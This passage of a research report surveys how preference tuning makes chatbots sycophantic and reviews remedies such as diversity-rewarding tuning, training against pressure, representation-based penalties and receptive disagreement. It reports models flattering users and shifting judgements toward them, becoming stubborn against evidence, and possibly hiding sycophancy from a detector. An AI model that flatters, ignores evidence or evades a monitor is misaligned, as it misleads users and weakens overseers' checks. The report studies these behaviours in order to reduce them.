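The length penalty did not make this model noticeably more sycophantic, though there was some reason to expect that it would. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. Telling someone they were wrong usually requires an explanation. A stronger length penalty could therefore favour endorsement in some models, but nobody has shown this. The experiment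 did not penalise flattery, so the idea that suppressing it would create a new stock phrase is only inferred from the length result and the algebra.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers cannot detect substitution by testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies, even if they know how good each reply is. The same reward model can improve one language model and damage another, depending on which replies each tends to write. To detect substitution, developers have to optimise a model against the corrected reward and check its writing, including features they were not trying to change. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two starting models.

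A review of 30 published methods for correcting such biases found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. For twelve of them, the optimised model did give better results, but the papers didn't report what happened to a stated set of other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results have the same gap, because the test pairs and RewardBench are both fixed sets of replies. Their augmented reward models might produce a plainer chatbot, or one that has replaced jargon with something else.

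### Rewarding variety

Developers can change which replies they pair in preference tuning so that training doesn't always push the model towards the same favoured reply. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that samples many replies to one prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then pairs the most unusual good reply with the most typical bad one, whereas ordinary preference tuning would pair the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 25%, every reply above 7.5 counts as good and every reply below 2.5 as bad. A reply can count as unusual because the model was unlikely to write it, because it contains rare words, or because another model picks it out.

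For the bus complaint, the method might rank a good reply that names the next transport committee meeting above a poor one that says "This isn't just about a bus". With enough such pairs, the model should learn that it doesn't need the stock contrast and that there are several good ways to answer.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When they asked the original model to invent a random person, it named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. With the new method, the names, birthplaces and jobs were up to 45.6% more varied than with ordinary preference tuning, and the quality score was higher. In story writing, variety increased by 74.6%, with win rates similar to standard methods.

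In one of the writing tasks, the model had to list five keywords for a story with a given title. Different keywords usually mean different ideas, but in a longer text a model can vary its wording and still make the same point, as Olmo 3 did. The results therefore don't show that the method would make public comments less alike. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) addresses this more directly by rewarding differences in meaning among replies to the same prompt, and applies this reward to role-play.

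Fixes at the preference stage can only protect the variety that remains after supervised fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can also restore some variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's Instruct version, which began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think model, regained a median of 40% of the lost variety by training on a wider range of examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that further fine-tuning can move a model's variety towards a target from either too low or too high. Broadening the example answers may therefore restore more variety than improving the preference algorithm. Users can also recover some variety without training by asking for several answers at once.

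### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Preference tuning can also teach a model to stand by a correct answer when a user objects, but the model may instead learn to stand by every answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested for this with two kinds of challenge. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, the user supplied a note with relevant evidence. A model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

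The researchers trained some copies of each model only to resist pressure and others both to resist pressure and to accept evidence. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as changes in percentage points. Training succeeds if the model gives in to pressure less often and accepts evidence more often.

| Questions | Resist only: gives way | Resist only: accepts evidence | Both: gives way | Both: accepts evidence |
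|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Lesser-known facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, the copy trained only to resist became much more stubborn, though a test of sycophancy alone would have shown a large improvement. Training on both skills avoided most of this damage in Llama 3.1, but the model gave way more often than before on the algebra problems. The combined training worked less well in some other models. Qwen3 8B rarely gave way to begin with, and training it to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four sets of questions.

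In a discussion, accepting evidence matters as much as resisting pressure. If the resident shows her chatbot a timetable proving that the number 14 still runs on Fridays, the chatbot should change its answer.

Editing the training data may not be enough even to prevent sycophancy, since Blank and colleagues found that it can grow from comparisons that show no preference for agreement. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed this case in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks sycophancy, measured how much movement along it changes the model's preference for one reply over the other, and penalised the square of that change. The model can still detect that a reply is sycophantic, but training discourages it from preferring the reply for that reason.

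In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method reduced sycophancy without changing the preference data or harming general abilities. Changing only the data or only the training loss had failed to do this. Like the agreement penalty, the method carries the risk that the model might learn to represent sycophancy in a form the detector misses. Fel and colleagues could detect sycophancy again after refitting a simple detector to the trained model.

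### Disagreement without coldness

People who worry about making chatbots less sycophantic often fear that the result will be cold. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, separate what a reply concludes from how it treats the other person's view. Receptiveness means showing that one has considered that view, for instance by acknowledging it, pointing out common ground or softening a claim, while still being free to disagree. Suppose the evening buses on route 14 ran nearly empty. A receptive reply to the resident might be:

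> Without the 14, your mother has no way to get to the clinic, and I can see why that makes you angry. I still think the case for bringing back the whole route is weak, because the evening buses were almost empty. A bus on clinic days would be easier to defend.

Like the reply at the start of the report, it acknowledges the mother's problem. But it also disagrees, gives a reason and suggests something the council could do.

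To find out whether people value this, the researchers took replies that told Reddit users they had been in the wrong and had models rewrite each one to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. Two hundred people then each compared five originals with their rewrites.

| Original written by | Gain in quality rating (7-point scale) | Preference for the rewrite when asked which the user would listen to (−2 to 2) |
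|---|---|---|
| People | +1.50 | +1.00 |
| Models | +0.13 | +0.24 |

Participants preferred the rewritten human comments to the originals by a wide margin. The gain for model replies was small (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24), probably because the original model replies were already much more receptive than the human comments. Participants who thought the Reddit user was in the wrong liked the rewritten human comments even more (+1.66), so sympathy for the user doesn't explain the preference.

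People liked a reply better when it acknowledged the other side, even though it told the user the same unwelcome thing. This weakens the idea that a developer has to choose between honesty and warmth. However, the participants were bystanders guessing how someone else would react, and the rewritten replies may also have had better prose.

Some tests of sycophancy partly measure how receptive a reply sounds. Isley and colleagues scored replies on validation, positivity, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing, which earlier researchers had used as signs of social sycophancy. The total score correlated with receptiveness at 0.64, and making human comments more receptive raised it even though 97.9% of the verdicts stayed the same. A developer who trained a model to lower such scores could therefore end up with the cold chatbot that people fear, without making its judgements any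 more independent.

A model made more receptive may also agree with users too readily. When Isley and colleagues simply told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, the models complied but also shifted their judgements towards the user. This shift nearly disappeared when each model first wrote its answer and then used a separate tool to rewrite it without changing the verdict. The same order might work in training, with one reward for the judgement and another for how the model expresses it, but they tested only instructions.

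### Written rules and recent measurements

Companies now also write documents on how their models should treat users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) explains that developers often generate training examples from such documents, although human feedback still plays a central role. The documents can therefore shape a model during both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

OpenAI and Anthropic give their models broadly similar instructions on flattery and engagement. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help users rather than flatter them or always agree, and not to encourage emotional reliance. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. The main difference is that OpenAI sets out specific rules, while Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and expects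 the model to apply them. No published comparison shows which approach works better against flattery.

A well-intended guideline can train the wrong behavior, as when an AI judge's rubric for supportiveness rewarded unwarranted agreement. A rule against flattery probably needs examples of warranted and unwarranted praise, and developers probably need to test whether the finished model follows it.

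In one recent test, Isley and colleagues described the same conflict to leading models twice, once from the user's point of view and once in the third person. An AI judge compared how much blame each model assigned in the two versions. A score of 0.5 means the point of view made no difference overall, and a higher score means a model blamed the user less in the version from the user's point of view.

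| Model | No instruction | Told to be receptive | Answer first, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.47–0.50 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.56 | not tested | not tested |

The three commercial models showed essentially no bias towards the user. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one signal in one kind of conversation, and the researchers caution that it doesn't show the models are independent in general. A model can also judge fairly and still flatter the user, and replies in the *EUDAIMONIA* tests failed more than half of the checks for flattery. A single "sycophancy score" for a company's latest model would hide the difference between biased judgment and flattery.

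### Launch decisions, demand and cost

A company can undo these changes at launch by choosing whichever version gets the best immediate reaction, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed. Enríquez and colleagues argue that the pressure is commercial as well as technical. Usage-based pricing and retention goals favour quick, pleasant conversations, and companies rarely measure what happens to users later. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes measuring these later effects, including changes in users' preferences and loss of skills, and using the results as rewards or limits in training.

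Some users prefer the agreeable version. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a study in which people discussed their opinions with chatbots that had different personas. On five-point scales, they rated an objective persona lower than the ordinary chatbot by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Two deliberately sycophantic personas were rated no higher than the ordinary chatbot, which was already quite sycophantic. A company might therefore lose approval by removing the usual amount of agreement but gain little by adding more. However, people may have disliked the objective persona's manner rather than its independence, in which case a more receptive version could recover some of the lost approval.

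In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% of the user discussions studied were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour. One user who worked in mental health defended its affirming approach. About 1.3% of the discussions described a loss of trust, because praise from a chatbot that praises everything carries no information. These percentages reflect only people who chose to discuss the subject, so they are a poor guide to what most users want.

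The remedies also cost money. Before preference tuning could begin in the keyword task, Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 replies for each of 5,000 training prompts, or half a million replies. Hindsight training needs a simulator or a long wait, and checking for reward bias substitution means optimising at least one extra model. These costs are modest for a large developer, but losing users to a more flattering competitor could cost more. Platforms can reduce that competitor's advantage only for text that people post, for example by ranking formulaic comments lower.

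In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, a company would have had a strong reason to choose the honest model if it had counted returned products, but no reason if it had relied on ratings from the end of the chat.
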